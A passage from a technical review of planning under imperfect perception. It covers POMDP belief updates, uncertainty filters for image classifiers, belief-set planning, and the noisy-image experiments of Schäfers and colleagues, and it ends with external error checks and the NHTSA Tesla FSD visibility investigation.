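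A bound of 145 is useless as an estimate because a single crossing can't lose more than 100. But the bound does show that a small shift in belief adds little loss when the stakes are moderate. If an error moves the belief in red from 15.5% to 14.5%, the car crosses instead of waiting. This adds only 0.5 to the expected loss, and the bound is 2, because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near the point where the planner switches between them.

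When the stakes are high, a small error in belief can cause a large loss. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1,000,000, waiting has a loss of 15, and there are 2 chances in 10,000 that a pedestrian is behind a parked van. Driving on has an expected loss of 200, so the car should wait. If an error lowers the probability of a pedestrian to zero, the belief moves by an L1 distance of only 0.0004, but the car drives on and its expected loss rises by 185.

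Small errors can also add up. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) studies systems that simplify their belief at every step to save computation. If each simplification adds an L1 error of at most ε, the expected distance from the exact belief after t steps is at most 4ε(t + 1). Discounting limits the effect on total reward. Such bounds are useful when ε is small, but a confident error can move the belief by an L1 distance of 1.45 in one step, out of a maximum of 2.

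### Unequal costs

If the penalty is w for waiting and c for running a red light, the planner crosses when its estimated probability of red is below w/c. Raising c makes the planner more cautious, but it also increases the penalty for each remaining error.

In the illustration, the car starts with an 80% belief that the light is red, so it crosses only if the perception model gives green a probability of at least 95.8%. If the penalty for running a red light were 1,000 instead of 100, the planner would cross only when its belief in red was below 1.5%. The model would then need to give green 99.6%, so the 98% error would do no harm. But a two-colour softmax model reaches 95.8% when green's logit leads red's by 3.1, and 99.6% when it leads by 5.6, so a tenfold increase in the penalty raises the required lead by less than 2.5. With the higher penalty, an error that still makes the car cross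 causes an expected loss of 785 instead of 65.

The opposite mistake causes a much smaller loss. Suppose the belief is 90% green before the new image, so crossing has an expected loss of 10 and the planner would cross. If the perception model then confidently misreads green as red, the car waits and the expected loss is 5. Two perception models with the same accuracy can therefore cause very different losses, depending on whether they mostly read red as green or green as red.

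### Actions that cannot be undone

A car that waits at a green light can cross as soon as a better image arrives. If the penalty of 15 for waiting is made up of 3 for each of five steps, a misreading that lasts one step adds only 3. A car that has entered the junction on red can't use a later image to avoid the penalty.

The damage therefore depends on whether the next correct image arrives while the car can still stop. Suppose the car needs one step to roll up to the line and can still brake there, at a loss of 5. It starts rolling after the 98% error, when its belief that the light is red is 7.5%. If the next image gives red a probability of 98% and the light has not changed, the two images cancel out and the belief returns to 80% red. The car brakes and loses 5 instead of 85. This works only if the second image doesn't share the first one's fault, as it would if the lens were dirty.

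### The value of looking again

A planner can often gather more information before it acts, for example by waiting for another image or moving to a better viewpoint. In a POMDP, it calculates the value of another observation from the possible results, the belief that would follow each one and the best action under that belief. Another observation has value only if it might change the planner's action.

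Suppose a second look would reveal the colour with certainty. The car would then wait on red and cross on green, with an expected loss of 15r. The value of the look is how much it reduces the expected loss compared with deciding now.

| Output for the first image | Belief in red | Cost of deciding now | Cost after a perfect look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80% | 15 | 12 | 3 |
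| 98% green | 7.5% | 7.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 99.9% green | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 99.99% green | 0.04% | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

A look has its highest value, 12.75, when the belief in red is 15% and the two actions have the same expected cost. The 98% error moves the belief closer to that point, which raises the calculated value of looking again. A planner would therefore take a perfect look that cost 5 and avoid the mistake. More extreme errors lower the calculated value, and at 99.9% confidence the planner would reject a look that cost 1. Under the 80% belief in red, that same look would reduce the expected cost from 80 to 12, because the car would otherwise cross.

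Real images are imperfect, so the planner also needs an estimate of how informative the next one will be. Schäfers and colleagues get this estimate by running the perception model on labelled images set aside for planning. If they used the labels instead, the planner would treat every image as revealing the colour with certainty. Their method lets the planner account for the model's uncertainty on those images, but if the images are all clear, the planner will overestimate how much another image helps in snow.

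A related problem arises when a planner relies on a separate component's estimate of its error. In *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations*, Donley and Moore (2026) simulated an aircraft landing on a ship's deck while the deck moved in and out of the camera's view. For predictions more than two seconds ahead, a planner that relied on the position estimator's reported uncertainty underpredicted the error by a factor of 5.7. A planner that predicted the estimator's error itself was within a factor of 1.3 and landed more accurately, though this comparison rests on only 16 pairs of trials.

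### Errors that change no action

If an ambulance is approaching, the car should wait whatever the colour of the light. Misreading red as green then changes the belief as much as it would without the ambulance, but does no harm. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2013) gives an industrial example. When a faulty machine stamps two parts, both are likely to be defective, so a belief that treats the two defects as independent can be badly wrong. If the factory makes a separate decision about each part, the error affects neither decision. The paper adds that a very small error elsewhere in the belief can have severe consequences.

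They therefore measure an error by the changes of plan it can cause. For each plan, they calculate which others the system might choose by mistake after approximating its belief, and how much worse the outcome would be. A plan here includes what the system will do after each later observation, because a wrong belief may leave the current action unchanged and still cause a bad choice a few steps later. The calculation requires knowing how the error changes the belief. A designer knows this for a deliberate simplification, but usually not for a misread image.

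Accuracy doesn't measure these differences. Suppose one perception model misreads ten of 100 images, always mistaking green for red, and another misreads two, always mistaking red for green. If every error determines the car's action, the first model causes ten unnecessary waits with a penalty of 15 each, or 150 in total. The second makes the car run two red lights with an extra penalty of 85 each, or 170 in total. The first model therefore does less damage, even though it is 90% accurate and the second is 98% accurate.

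### Planning from a set of likely states

A planner can guard against some errors by looking for a plan that works in several likely states. Azran and Keren tested whether their sets of likely states help with this, again using probabilities from GPT-4.1. In one domain, tested on 1,200 photorealistic images, the planner had to rearrange blocks and spheres. In the other, tested on 600 images, a robot with one gripper had to sort groceries between tables.

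Three methods used the same calibrated probabilities for individual facts, such as whether one block was on another:

- The best-guess method gives every fact its more likely value and plans from that single state.
- The abstention method fixes the facts whose confidence is above a threshold and leaves both values open for the rest. It searches for the highest threshold at which the planner can still find a plan that works for every remaining combination.
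- The belief-set method ranks the possible states by probability. Instead of stopping at a fixed target, it searches for the largest group of top-ranked states for which a single plan works.

A task counted as a success if the plan reached the goal from the true state.

| Method | Blocks | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Abstention | 16.8% | 73.3% |
| Belief set | 32.6% | 80.0% |

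Abstention discards less than the threshold filter at the junction, because it keeps the confident facts from an image and leaves only the uncertain ones open. It still barely improved on the best guess in the blocks domain. One reason is that every open fact doubles the number of combinations, many of them unlikely. To cover about 90% of the probability for the groceries, abstention needed an average of 1,139 states, compared with 27 for the belief-set method. Abstention also treats every confident fact as certain, so a single confident error rules out the true state.

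Ranking whole states can recover from some confident errors because it excludes impossible states. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that block A is on block B and a 90% probability that A is on block C. Abstention with a threshold of 85% would accept both as true, although A can't be in two places. If the system instead multiplies the probabilities, removes the impossible state and rescales the rest, "only on B" gets 66%, "only on C" gets 31%, and "on neither" gets 3%. The two confident but contradictory answers become an uncertain belief, and the planner can look for a plan that works whether A is on B or on C.

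The ablations, in which Azran and Keren changed one part of the method at a time, support this explanation. When they kept only rules that shared no facts with one another, success fell to 16.2% for the blocks and 73.2% for the groceries, about the same as with abstention. When they repeated the experiment and gave abstention the same full set of rules, the belief-set method still did better by 15.7 percentage points on the blocks and 5.2 on the groceries, so the rules alone were not enough. Replacing an approximate calculation of the states' probabilities with an exact one changed success by at most 0.7 points.

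The groceries results also show that a wrong state does not always lead to failure. The best guess matched the true state in only 28% of the images, but planning from it succeeded in 70.7% of the tasks. The robot's grasping action works whichever table an item is on, so many errors about an item's location do not make the plan fail. On the blocks, the best guess matched the true state in 79% of the images, yet planning from it succeeded in only 16.7% of the tasks, even though the planner always succeeded when given the true state. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the improvement on the blocks is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

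Planning with sets helped modestly on tasks where planning from the best guess failed although a working plan existed. With sets that held at least half of the probability, the planner solved 5.7% of 1,000 such blocks tasks and 21.2% of 146 such groceries tasks. Abstention solved none of the blocks tasks and 1.4% of the groceries tasks. Where planning from the best guess had succeeded, planning with sets still solved at least 97% of the tasks.

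Azran and Keren repeated the tests with five open models. In the blocks tasks, belief sets improved on the best guess for every model, raising success from 35% to 84% with Gemma 4 31B. In the groceries tasks, they helped with four of the six models, raising success from 31% to 69% with Qwen3-VL-32B. With the two smallest Gemma models, every method succeeded in only 10% to 12% of the groceries tasks, because the models' probabilities contained too little information.

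None of these images was deliberately corrupted, so the results don't show how well belief sets handle snow or sensor noise. A confident error can also leave the true state outside the set. At the junction, after the 98% error, a set with a 90% target would contain only green, because green alone has a probability of 92.5%, and the planner would cross. A 95% target would include red and make the car wait. With only two colours, an 85% target gives the same choices as the 15% rule for expected cost. The right target therefore depends on how bad each wrong action would be, and for any target below 100%, a more confident error can still leave the true state out of the set.

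The method reports the total probability of the chosen set as its confidence in the plan. Azran and Keren grouped the blocks tasks by number of objects and plan length, and found that groups with higher confidence also had higher success rates (a correlation of 0.87). This helps in judging which kinds of task are hard, but it does not show that confidence can be used to identify a bad plan within a group. At the junction, the set containing only green has a probability of 92.5%, but its plan is wrong.

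Abstention does much better when the system marks which facts are uncertain. In a test with 115 simulated household tasks, Azran and Keren gave every hidden fact a probability of 50% and set all the others to their most likely values. The best guess succeeded in 72% of the tasks, abstention in 90% and belief sets in 93%. The difference between abstention and belief sets was too small to distinguish from chance, and abstention needed less than half the planning time. After one hidden fact was revealed without error, the three success rates rose to 80%, 93% and 97%. This observation helped because the system had marked the fact as unknown, whereas a planner has little reason to check a fact after a confident error.

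### Telling a driving agent about its uncertainty

The planners above calculate their actions from a belief. An agent can instead learn by trial and error how to act on what it perceives, and its inputs can include the uncertainty of that perception. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra input helps in the CARLA driving simulator. The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible, behind two cars that occasionally braked. It received rewards for speed and for finishing, and penalties for colliding or running out of time.

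The agent saw the road as a simplified overhead map. To simulate perception errors, the experimenters removed other cars from this map while the cars stayed on the road. They trained three agents. The first always had a correct map. The second had a map that sometimes omitted cars without warning. The third had the same faulty maps, plus a signal identifying the missing cars.

The agent trained on correct maps finished 85% of its drives when the map was correct. When the map left out the nearest car ahead but still showed another car beyond it, the agent always hit the missing car, because it had learned to treat the road as clear wherever the map showed no cars.

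The two agents trained on faulty maps drove more cautiously. The table shows their results on 60 test drives in which the fault kept changing.

| Measure | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the drive | 58% | 33% |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a drive, in time steps | 3,818 | 2,516 |

Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the warning helps the agent adapt. In one drive, it moved closer to the car ahead when the signal showed that the map was correct, and it slowly fell back when a car ahead was missing. But the agent's completion rate was 25 percentage points lower with the warning than without it. The rate was also lower in every other condition they tested, including by 10 points when the map was correct throughout. The agent with the warning had a shorter average time, but this may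 not mean it drove faster, because a collision ends a drive early. Each result comes from one trained agent, so chance differences in training may explain part of the gap. Still, the agent used accurate information about uncertainty to drive less defensively, and the experiment does not support the idea that such information automatically makes driving safer.

The warning signal in this experiment was always correct, unlike any real uncertainty score. A confident error would be a car missing from the map with no warning, and Grabowsky and colleagues did not test the warned agent on that case. This agent had learned to follow more closely when the signal indicated a correct map, so it might be more vulnerable to such an error than the agent that never received warnings and always kept its distance.

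## What the noisy-image experiments found

Schäfers and colleagues tested filtering in complete systems where an image classifier supplied the uncertainty scores and a planner acted on the resulting belief. They ran the systems on four simulated tasks, first with clean images and then with a growing share of noisy ones. When most images were noisy, strict filtering increased the reward on the traffic-light task but reduced it on a task with photographs of flowers.

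### The four tasks

The traffic-light task, Intersection, puts the car on a road with six positions before the end point. At each step, the car waits, for a penalty of 1, or moves one or two positions. Arriving on green or yellow carries no penalty, arriving on red carries a penalty of 100, and an ambulance adds another 200. The car always has access to its exact position. Its audio sensor never misses an ambulance, but it gives a false alarm half the time when there is none. The simulator also gives the car a photograph of a real traffic light, chosen at random from those of the right colour.

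In FlowerGrid, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid in which each cell has its own type of flower. The agent has to work out its location from a photograph of the flower in its cell. It must pick one particular flower, for a reward of 10, and then reach the bottom-right corner, for a reward of 100. Picking a poisonous flower gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, and any other wrong pick gives a reward of −1. A move succeeds with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is or ends up in a random neighbouring cell.

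The other two tasks are versions of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. One map has 4 × 4 cells and the other 8 × 8. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A picture from above shows the agent's location. At some steps the ice is slippery, which can send the agent in the wrong direction, and a sensor always reports correctly whether it is slippery.

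All four tasks multiply rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay. A car that waited forever at the junction would therefore score −20, a reference point for the results below.

### Classifiers, planners and baselines

Schäfers and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the traffic lights, they used a ResNet-18, froze its image-processing layers and trained only new final layers, for five passes through the data. They used another ResNet-18 for FrozenLake and an EfficientNet-B2, trained for 20 passes, for FlowerGrid. Each classifier got more than 80% of its clean test images right. The fitted temperatures were 0.961 for Intersection, 0.984 for FlowerGrid and 1.222 for FrozenLake.

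Each image collection had separate parts for training the classifier, for planning and for the final test, so in the final test the systems acted on images that neither the classifier nor the planner had used.

Schäfers and colleagues mainly used HSVI (heuristic search value iteration), a planner that computes a policy before the system starts to act, and gave it 300 seconds per task. They ran it with no filter, with the threshold filter and with the weighted filter. Unless they state otherwise, they measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and set the threshold filter's limit to 0.1. They also combined the threshold filter with POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures at every step.

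They compared these systems with five others:

- Oracle uses HSVI and always receives the true visual state, as if its perception were perfect.
- NoPerc uses HSVI and ignores the images.
- PSRL-HSVI treats the classifier's output for the latest image as its belief, so it makes no use of earlier images.
- PSRL-DQN passes the classifier's output to a second network, which learns by trial and error which action to take.
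- DQN learns by trial and error directly from the images, with several recent frames as its memory.

### Returns on clean images

The table gives the discounted reward per episode, averaged over 1,000 episodes except for POMCP, which could take up to 600 seconds per step and ran for only ten episodes.

| System | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake 4 × 4 | FrozenLake 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
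| Oracle | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI, no filter | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI, weighted filter | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| HSVI, threshold filter | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| PSRL-HSVI | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| PSRL-DQN | −4.03 | 40.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| DQN | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| POMCP, threshold filter | −15.7 | 30.8 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| NoPerc | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

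The images add about 12 points on Intersection and 33.5 on FlowerGrid, measured as the difference between Oracle and NoPerc. Without a filter, HSVI captured at least 96% of this gain on both tasks. The threshold filter lost 7% of the gain on Intersection and 13% on FlowerGrid because it discarded clean images that would have helped. On FrozenLake, filtering clean images made almost no difference.

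PSRL-HSVI did well on three tasks but scored more than 11 points below unfiltered HSVI on FlowerGrid, where the classifier was least accurate. Schäfers and colleagues explain that a belief includes information from earlier steps and the rules of movement, which can correct a misread photograph. PSRL-HSVI uses only the classifier's latest output. Its 0.16-point lead on Intersection means little, because the penalty for running a red light is 100 before discounting, so about two extra red lights in 1,000 episodes would produce the same difference.

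The POMCP results are weaker evidence still, since a single red light in ten episodes moves the average by up to 10 points. Schäfers and colleagues write that POMCP beats NoPerc on every task, but in their table it is slightly behind on Intersection. They attribute the low scores to an inefficient implementation. To support this, they compared POMCP's approximate belief, which it stores as a set of sampled states, with a belief computed by the full update. The L1 distance between the two, which can be at most 2, stayed below 0.4 on three tasks and reached 0.7 on the larger lake. This comparison tests only the sampling, because both beliefs rely on the same classifier and can agree closely even when both are wrong.

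### Two kinds of noise

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The milder corruption, which the paper calls additive noise, changed 40% of the pixels for the traffic lights, 30% for the flowers and the small lake, and 20% for the large lake. Schäfers and colleagues chose these percentages so that each classifier's accuracy fell to about 0.4. The stronger corruption, pure noise, replaced the whole image with salt-and-pepper noise, which removed any useful evidence that an image with additive noise may still contain.

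The experiments then varied the noise probability, the share of noisy images, from zero to one. The classifiers never trained on noisy images, but the planner used them because the planning images had the same noise probability as the test images.

HSVI, the planner, had an advantage because it used the true labels of images that might come next. For each such image, it computes the belief the system would hold after seeing it, even if the classifier misreads it, and picks the plan that looks best under that belief. It then uses the true label to calculate how well that plan would do. HSVI therefore accounts in advance for how often later images will produce false beliefs, and it can avoid plans that depend on those images. It still can't detect that its current belief is wrong.

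### Results with noisy images

On FlowerGrid and both lakes, all three versions of HSVI with the belief update performed well at every noise probability. Their rewards fell more slowly than those of the other learned systems as noise became more likely, and they stayed ahead of NoPerc, which has no camera, until almost all images were noisy. DQN kept up with them under additive noise on Intersection and the small lake, but did worse everywhere else. PSRL-DQN kept up on Intersection and the lakes, but not on FlowerGrid. Both DQN and PSRL-DQN had learned to rely on the camera, and they sometimes did much worse than NoPerc.

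All three belief-based systems lost more on Intersection than on the other tasks. Schäfers and colleagues attribute this to the traffic-light classifier, which was often wrong with high confidence on noisy images. The filter accepted these wrong outputs, and they caused larger errors in the belief.

The threshold filter with Monte Carlo dropout still did better than NoPerc in every experiment. But when all the images are pure noise, the camera provides no information, so even an ideal filter could only match the best policy that ignores the camera. Any lead over NoPerc in that case must come from chance or from the planner's approximations.

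Schäfers and colleagues then compared several limits under additive noise, on Intersection and FlowerGrid only. Stricter limits improved the reward on Intersection when the noise probability was high, but reduced it on FlowerGrid, where the system with no filter did best. Judging by the graphs' scales, the gains reached roughly 15 points and the losses roughly 10. The weighted filter did well on both tasks and has no limit to tune, so Schäfers and colleagues consider it an attractive choice.

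The last comparison tested the three uncertainty scores, each with a limit of 0.1. One minus the top probability did slightly better than the other two on FlowerGrid but was clearly the worst on Intersection. The scale of the Intersection graph extends down to −30, which suggests that filtering by top probability did worse than NoPerc's −15.4 and worse than a car that never moved. If so, the threshold filter's consistent lead over NoPerc depended on the choice of uncertainty score.

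### Why stricter limits helped against confident errors

Schäfers and colleagues write that uncertainty scores can't detect the confident errors on Intersection. Yet stricter limits improved the results there, so they must have filtered out some harmful readings.

The two findings are compatible because whether an error counts as confident depends on the uncertainty limit. A classifier might misread one red light as green with 93% confidence and another with 98%. If the uncertainty score is one minus the top probability, these readings score 0.07 and 0.02. Both pass a limit of 0.1, but a limit of 0.05 removes only the first. Filtering on Intersection therefore removed some harmful readings, but those that remained kept the reward lower than it would otherwise have been.

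The improvement does not prove that the score separated right readings from wrong ones, because even discarding noisy readings at random helps if acting on them is worse on average than ignoring them. The previous section used penalties of 100 for running a red light and 15 for waiting. Suppose that when the classifier reads a noisy light as green, the light is green 40% of the time, red 30% and yellow 30%. A car that crosses on every such reading loses 30 on average. If a filter discards half of these readings at random and the car waits each time, the average loss falls to 22.5. If the filter discards all of them, it falls to 15.

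A fair test would compare the threshold filter with one that randomly discards the same share of images. If the threshold filter did better, that would show that its score helps identify wrong readings. The paper does not include this comparison or the filter's acceptance rates for right and wrong readings.

### The same accuracy is worth more with more classes

Schäfers and colleagues suggest that the FlowerGrid result arose because the classifier was often unsure between only a few flowers. If it gives one flower 60% and another 40%, it has nearly ruled out the remaining 23. A threshold filter that rejects predictions when one minus the top probability exceeds 0.1 discards all of this information. The weighted filter keeps most of it. With an uncertainty of 0.4, it lowers the top flower to 37.6% and gives each ruled-out flower 1.6%, so the top flower is still rated more than 23 times as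 likely as any of them.

Schäfers and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the tasks could contribute to the same result. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are illustrations, not results from the paper.

An accuracy of 0.4 means something different in each task. If a classifier chooses among n classes, is right with probability a, and spreads its errors evenly, its answer favours the true class over any other by a likelihood ratio of

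a(n − 1) / (1 − a)

The table applies this to the four tasks. The last column gives the average information in one answer if all classes are equally likely beforehand.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy of a random guess | Likelihood ratio at 0.4 accuracy | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 3 | 33% | 1.3 | 0.01 bits |
| FrozenLake 4 × 4 | 16 | 6% | 10 | 0.7 bits |
| FlowerGrid | 25 | 4% | 16 | 0.9 bits |
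| FrozenLake 8 × 8 | 64 | 1.6% | 42 | 1.4 bits |

A filter loses almost nothing by discarding a noisy image on Intersection, because the image is barely better than no image. But an equally inaccurate answer on FlowerGrid is strong evidence, so discarding it loses a lot of useful information.

The rules of movement widen this difference. From any cell of the flower grid, the agent can reach at most five cells, including the one it is in. Most wrong answers are cells out of reach, so the belief update rules them out. At the junction, the light can usually turn into the colour that the classifier might wrongly report, so the update usually can't rule out the error.

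To see the combined effect, suppose both classifiers are correct 40% of the time, spread their errors evenly and give every answer 98% confidence. An agent in the middle of the flower grid tries to move right. If its random moves are equally likely to end in any of the five reachable cells, it reaches the intended cell with probability 0.68 and each of the other four with probability 0.08. Without an image, its best guess of its location is therefore correct 68% of the time.

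The noisy image helps the agent even though the classifier is badly overconfident. The classifier's answer is correct 40% of the time and is one of the four wrong but reachable cells 10% of the time. The other 50% of the time, the answer is a cell out of reach, and the belief doesn't change. The agent's best guess is right in 90% of the cases where the move succeeded and in 40% of the others, or 74% overall.

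If the light is instead red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, the best guess without an image is red, which is right 80% of the time. With the image, an answer of red or green at 98% confidence overrides the earlier belief, while an answer of yellow changes nothing because yellow is impossible here. The best guess with the image is therefore right for 70% of red lights and 40% of green ones, or 64% overall. Rejecting every noisy image would lose the agent 6 percentage points on the grid but gain the car 16 points at the junction.

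The consequences of an error also differ. On the flower grid, a wrong turn usually adds a few steps, but picking a poisonous flower ends the episode and forfeits the 100 points for reaching the corner. At the junction, entering on red immediately subtracts 100 points.

### Which mistakes the traffic-light classifier may have made

The real errors on Intersection were probably not spread evenly. Its photographs come from a public data set of 904 red lights, 536 green and 44 yellow, according to PyPI's *traffic light classifier* page. Classifying the clean images is easy. The hand-built classifier on that page, which detects saturated, bright regions, gets 99.66% of its test images right.

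With this mix of colours, always answering red would be right 61% of the time. The noisy classifier was right only about 40% of the time, so it did not simply default to the most common colour. Its accuracy is closer to the 36% it would get by always answering green. Geirhos and colleagues found that noise can push most images into one class. The classifier's accuracy is consistent with that effect but does not prove that it happened here.

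If the mix of colours is the same in the noisy images, the classifier must have misread at least a third of the red lights, because 60% of all its answers were wrong and only 39% of the lights were green or yellow. The task has no penalty for arriving on yellow, so misreading red as either green or yellow is dangerous because it can lead the car to cross.

On FlowerGrid, the same accuracy shows that the classifier did not give every photograph one label, because doing so would be right about 4% of the time if the flowers were equally common.

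The flower classifier was also trained on randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured photographs, while the description of the traffic-light classifier includes no such variation. The confident errors on Intersection may therefore come partly from how that classifier was built and trained. Temperature scaling contributed very little, since the temperature of 0.961 raises a confidence of 98.0% only to 98.3%.

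### One limit for three different scores

The poor result for top probability on Intersection may be due more to the limit than to the score. A limit of 0.1 is much stricter for entropy than for top probability. Schäfers and colleagues define an uncertainty score as a number between 0 and 1, but they give entropy in bits, which can reach 4.64 for 25 flowers. They do not mention dividing entropy by its maximum. The table shows how confident a prediction must be to pass in either case, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes.

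| Score, with a limit of 0.1 | Three colours | 25 flowers |
|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 90% | 90% |
| Entropy in bits | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 98.0% | 95.6% |

Entropy is stricter in all four cases. Stricter limits helped on Intersection and hurt on FlowerGrid, so this difference alone would make top probability look worse on Intersection and slightly better on FlowerGrid, which is what Schäfers and colleagues found.

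With three colours, entropy and one minus the top probability should work about equally well as scores at high confidence. A prediction with 98% confidence has an entropy between 0.14 and 0.16 bits, depending on how the other 2% is divided. At 97% confidence, the range is 0.19 to 0.22 bits. These ranges don't overlap, so both scores rank the 98% prediction as more certain. Lowering the limit on one minus the top probability to between 0.01 and 0.02 should therefore give nearly the same filter as an entropy limit of 0.1.

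Monte Carlo dropout is harder to compare because the paper does not specify how the spread between runs is turned into one number. If that number is the standard deviation of a probability, it can never exceed 0.5, so one of the limits used in the experiments, 0.5, would reject nothing. The weighted filter, which ignores an image once its uncertainty reaches 0.5, would almost never ignore one completely. Choosing each score's limit so that all three scores accept the same share of images would make the comparison fair.

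### Limits of the experiments

All the corrupted images contain salt-and-pepper noise. Snow, glare, blur and darkness change an image in other ways, and a classifier that is overconfident under one fault may be uncertain under another. The simulator also draws a new image at every step, so the experiments do not cover persistent faults such as a dirty lens.

Planning with noisy images is another favourable condition, because a designer rarely knows in advance how many images will be corrupted, or how. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that the conditions an agent meets never exactly match the data behind the model of its perception errors. In *Compositional Learning-based Planning for Vision POMDPs*, Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues (2021) gave an earlier planner for camera images a harder test in this respect. They tested it on kinds of image noise that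 were absent from training and found it robust to them.

The classifiers were small and quick to train, and the tasks had few states. The confidence bands in the graphs cover the value of the tested policy, so they don't show how much the results would change with a newly trained classifier. Besides the inconsistent red-light probabilities, the printed task descriptions mistakenly list the target flower's cell among the poisonous ones. Anyone repeating the experiments would need the released code to determine which values the simulator used.

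### Related experiments from 2026

Discarding a reading can do harm when the system has nothing good to use instead. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) studies a drone that lines itself up with a ground vehicle. A fixed model predicts the heading from the vehicle's position and size in the image. A filter accepts a prediction only if the vehicle looks large enough and the last few predictions agree closely. Otherwise, the drone repeats its previous command. Ahmari and colleagues added noise to the measured position, not to the image.

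At the highest noise level, the filter accepted only 1.6% of predictions. Their average error was 0.44 degrees, compared with 0.75 for all predictions, so the filter did select better ones. But the drone's commands were wrong by an average of 3.2 degrees, more than four times the error with no filter, because the drone kept repeating old commands. Even without added noise, the filter raised the average command error from 0.094 to 0.102 degrees. Moving the command part of the way towards each rejected prediction greatly reduced the problem. The weighted filter does something similar to the belief, and this result supports the idea that an uncertain reading can be worth using at reduced weight.

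Szczecina (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception*, studied errors that favour one direction, using a simulation without images. Fifty agents search for food among 20 stationary predators. Each agent receives a noisy label, "food" or "predator", and a noisy measurement, which it combines into a probability. One group of agents always acts on the more likely answer. A second group acts only if the probability exceeds 65% and otherwise takes a step in a random direction. A third group uses energy to make a second, more accurate observation when it is unsure.

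When both kinds of label error were equally common, the threshold helped. Agents without it survived about 650 of 750 steps when 20% of labels were wrong, but only 200 steps when half were wrong. Survival fell much more gradually for agents with the threshold. In other runs, predators were 1.5 times as likely to carry the wrong label. At the highest noise level, 75% of predators were labeled "food", and agents with the threshold died about as early as those without it. A traffic-light classifier that mostly reads red as green is similar, because its errors also favor the dangerous action. Agents that spent resources on a second observation survived longest at every noise level, although more of them starved as the noise increased.

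## Checks that do not rely on the model's own confidence

In the experiments of Schäfers and colleagues, the uncertainty score came from the same perception model that had misread the image. A separate check can do better, but only if it flags errors that the uncertainty filter accepts. Suppose a model misreads 60 of 100 corrupted images and the filter accepts 30 of those errors. A check that flags half of all the errors could catch anywhere from none to all of the accepted ones, depending on how many of the errors it flags were already rejected by the filter.

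Designers should therefore test a check on the predictions that the filter accepts. The formula for the odds of error still applies if both acceptance rates are measured on those predictions. In the earlier illustration with corrupted images, 56% of accepted predictions were wrong, or odds of 5 to 4. If a check passes 10% of these errors and 80% of the correct predictions, the odds fall to 5 to 32, an error rate of 14%.

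### Image quality

The simplest check measures a property of the image, such as average brightness or sharpness, before it reaches the perception model and rejects the image if the result is outside a fixed range. Ferdous recommended checking image quality where severe underexposure is possible, because neither of the model's confidence signals was much use in severe low light. A brightness check doesn't use the model's output, so the model's confidence doesn't affect it.

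An image-quality check can reject a dark photograph that clearly shows a green lamp and accept a bright, sharp one in which snow covers the lamp. If the lamp fills 20 × 20 pixels of an image with a million pixels, covering it changes the average brightness by at most 0.04% of the full range.

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) gives an example from robot navigation. Spatial entropy, a measure of variation across an image, can identify blurred or textureless images. But it does not flag the crisp corners of a moving object's shadow, which caused failures in the navigation software they studied.

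### A visibility detector under investigation

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a degradation detection system that should alert the driver when poor visibility impairs FSD. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles.

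In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an engineering analysis. NHTSA's closing record for the first stage lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The new stage focuses on whether the detector can recognise degraded performance and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

These records describe a suspected but unproven defect. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still referred to a "potential failure" and asked Tesla for more information. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla introduced the detector when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that a later update to the detector would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

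The investigation covers the timing of alerts as well as detection. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in two seconds, so even a correct alert can come too late.

### Unusual images

An out-of-distribution detector flags images that differ from the training data. Many detectors look for this difference in the perception network's internal features. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the image's features x with the average features μ of a class:

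d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the features normally vary and which ones vary together. A deviation counts for less in a direction where the features vary a lot. The detector flags the image if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a limit.

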